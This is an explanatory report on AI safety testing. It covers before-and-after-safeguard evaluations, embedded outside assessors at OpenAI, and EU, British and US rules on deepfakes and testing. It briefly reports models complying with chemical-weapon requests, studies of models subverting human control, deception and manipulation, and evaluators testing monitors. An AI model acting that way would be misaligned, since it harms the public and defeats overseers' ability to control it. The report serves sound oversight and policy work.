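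Even a published failure rate can hide an important weakness if it covers only the finished product. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should test their models both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. Testing before shows what could happen if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model, and testing after shows whether the safeguards work. A model might look safe because its safeguards are strong or because it knows little that is dangerous. If it knows little, a more capable successor could be unsafe with the same safeguards.

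Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a research organisation, illustrated the argument with four models from 2024. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make and counted how often each model complied. For the illustration, they treated more than 60% accuracy as dangerous knowledge and more than 20% compliance as a failure of the safeguards.

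| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous on knowledge alone, and only the second column shows that GPT-4o would often help. Bowen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and they had to test the released models because they couldn't get versions without safeguards. The case study therefore shows why both results matter, but not how dangerous any of the models was.

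The argument needs some changes to work for everyday harms. Almost any good image generator can draw a naked person, so developers would learn little from testing that ability. With medical advice, more knowledge usually makes a model safer. Developers would learn more by comparing how often the model produces a harmful result with its filters off and how often the same result reaches a user with them on.

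OpenAI published similar figures for Images 2.0 in April but not for Images 2.5 in September, so readers learned less about the newer model in this respect.

Developers have a reasonable objection to publishing everything. Google told the Stanford researchers that, for safety and security reasons, it withholds the material needed to repeat its safeguard tests. Publishing the prompts could help attackers, and later models might learn the prompts during training. But publishing two percentages for each kind of harm would create neither problem.

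### What outside testers examine

Developers already give some outsiders access to their models before release, mostly to study severe risks. OpenAI described early testing of its o3 model in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. US and British government institutes tested o3's cyber and biological abilities, and the British institute also examined chemical risks, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. The research organisation METR tested how well the model could act on its own.

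Outside red teamers do look for everyday harms. According to OpenAI (2025), its network of outside experts covers "societal harms" as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Google told the Stanford researchers that its outside groups can turn down a model's filters. Google pays these groups but did not name them, and it decides how severe each problem is. An outside group might find a serious failure that Google rates as minor, and the public would have no way to know.

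In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators access like that of an employee. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four groups on November 16. The work covers alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), safeguards and monitoring:

- Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
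- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed during a very large training run, and plans to test the monitors themselves.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

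Several researchers told NPR that this fell short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

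*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the terms for publication, which are better than critics of self-assessment might expect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

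No outside group appears to have comparable access to study everyday harms. Transluce comes closest because it is reviewing tests for manipulation. It has also tested how chatbots treat people in crisis, but its work inside OpenAI is on a different subject. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a set of recommendations from the governance research group GovAI, similarly prioritizes how companies monitor, secure and align the AI they use internally.

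This emphasis makes sense because some of the worst risks could arise inside a company long before release, when outsiders can't see the model at all, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. Everyday harms, by contrast, mostly happen after release, when outsiders can test the product like any other customer. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade eight companies, includes a category for current harms, according to Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025).

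But a customer can't test a product before launch, see how often people try to misuse it, or check the company's grading. An assessor could help with these problems without spending months inside the company. If 1% of the pictures that OpenAI's software labelled safe were unsafe, an assessor who checked 300 of those labelled safe, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, and one person could do this in an afternoon. The assessor could also publish the number of requests that the monitor flagged each week without revealing anyone's prompts.

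Such an assessor would still depend on the company's cooperation. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside safety assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less reasonable if people are already using the product and need a warning. As long as the developer chooses the subjects, outsiders may also never examine a harm that it would rather not discuss.

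### What the law requires before release

Governments could settle part of this dispute by requiring tests. Most rules that apply to everyday harms instead punish a company after the harm has occurred, or require safeguards without specifying how to test them.

The strictest new rule is the European Union's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The provision on adults, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, made without their explicit consent. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

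The ban covers more than apps sold for undressing people. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, Kitson (2026) explains that providers may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such material, for example abuse detection. A company can hardly know that its safeguards are adequate without testing them, so the ban gives it a strong reason to test before release.

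However, the provision Jarovsky quotes doesn't describe a test or set a maximum failure rate, so a regulator could call the 0.52% failure rate for sexual pictures from Images 2.5 adequate or inadequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), so companies must comply before they have the final version. The provision's wording may also leave out many of the pictures Grok made, since someone in a bikini is not obviously showing "intimate parts".

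The EU's AI Act explicitly requires testing, but mainly for larger dangers. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them for "systemic risks", including by trying to make them produce harmful outputs. The code of practice that many developers follow lists four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Systemic risks can also include serious, widespread effects on health or fundamental rights. Large numbers of fake nudes might qualify, but the developer is the first to judge whether they do.

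The Digital Services Act, the EU law behind X's yearly risk reports, comes closer to covering everyday harms. Very large online platforms must also assess risks such as the spread of illegal content before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. This duty applies to platforms and search engines, not to every AI developer. The Commission's open investigation of X over Grok will test how effective this duty is.

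British law has been an obstacle to testing. Making an image of child sexual abuse is a crime, so a tester who gets a model to produce one may have committed an offence. In November 2025, the government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests under safeguards. The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. It would allow developers to run these tests but not require them to.

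The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The order did not require them to run any new tests. A company that makes a false claim about its safety tests can be liable for deception, which encourages honesty but may also lead companies to disclose less.

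The table separates duties before release from consequences afterwards.

| Rule | Everyday harms it reaches | Duty before release | Consequence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on sexual deepfake tools | Sexual deepfakes; child sexual abuse material | Adequate safeguards, so testing in practice | Fines |
| EU rules for the most powerful models | Only harms large enough to be systemic | Testing | Fines |
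| EU Digital Services Act | Illegal content and other risks on very large platforms | Risk assessment before critical new features | Fines |
| British proposal on authorised testing | Child sexual abuse material; extreme pornography; intimate images made without consent | None (permission to test) | Existing criminal law |
| US Federal Trade Commission's powers | Unfair or deceptive practices, including those affecting children | None | Investigations and legal action |

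None of these rules appears to require the developer of an ordinary chatbot to test it for bad medical advice, stereotyping or emotional dependence, unless the effects are large enough to count as systemic. Liability is a poor substitute for testing in these cases, because people who don't connect the harm with a chatbot's answers won't sue.
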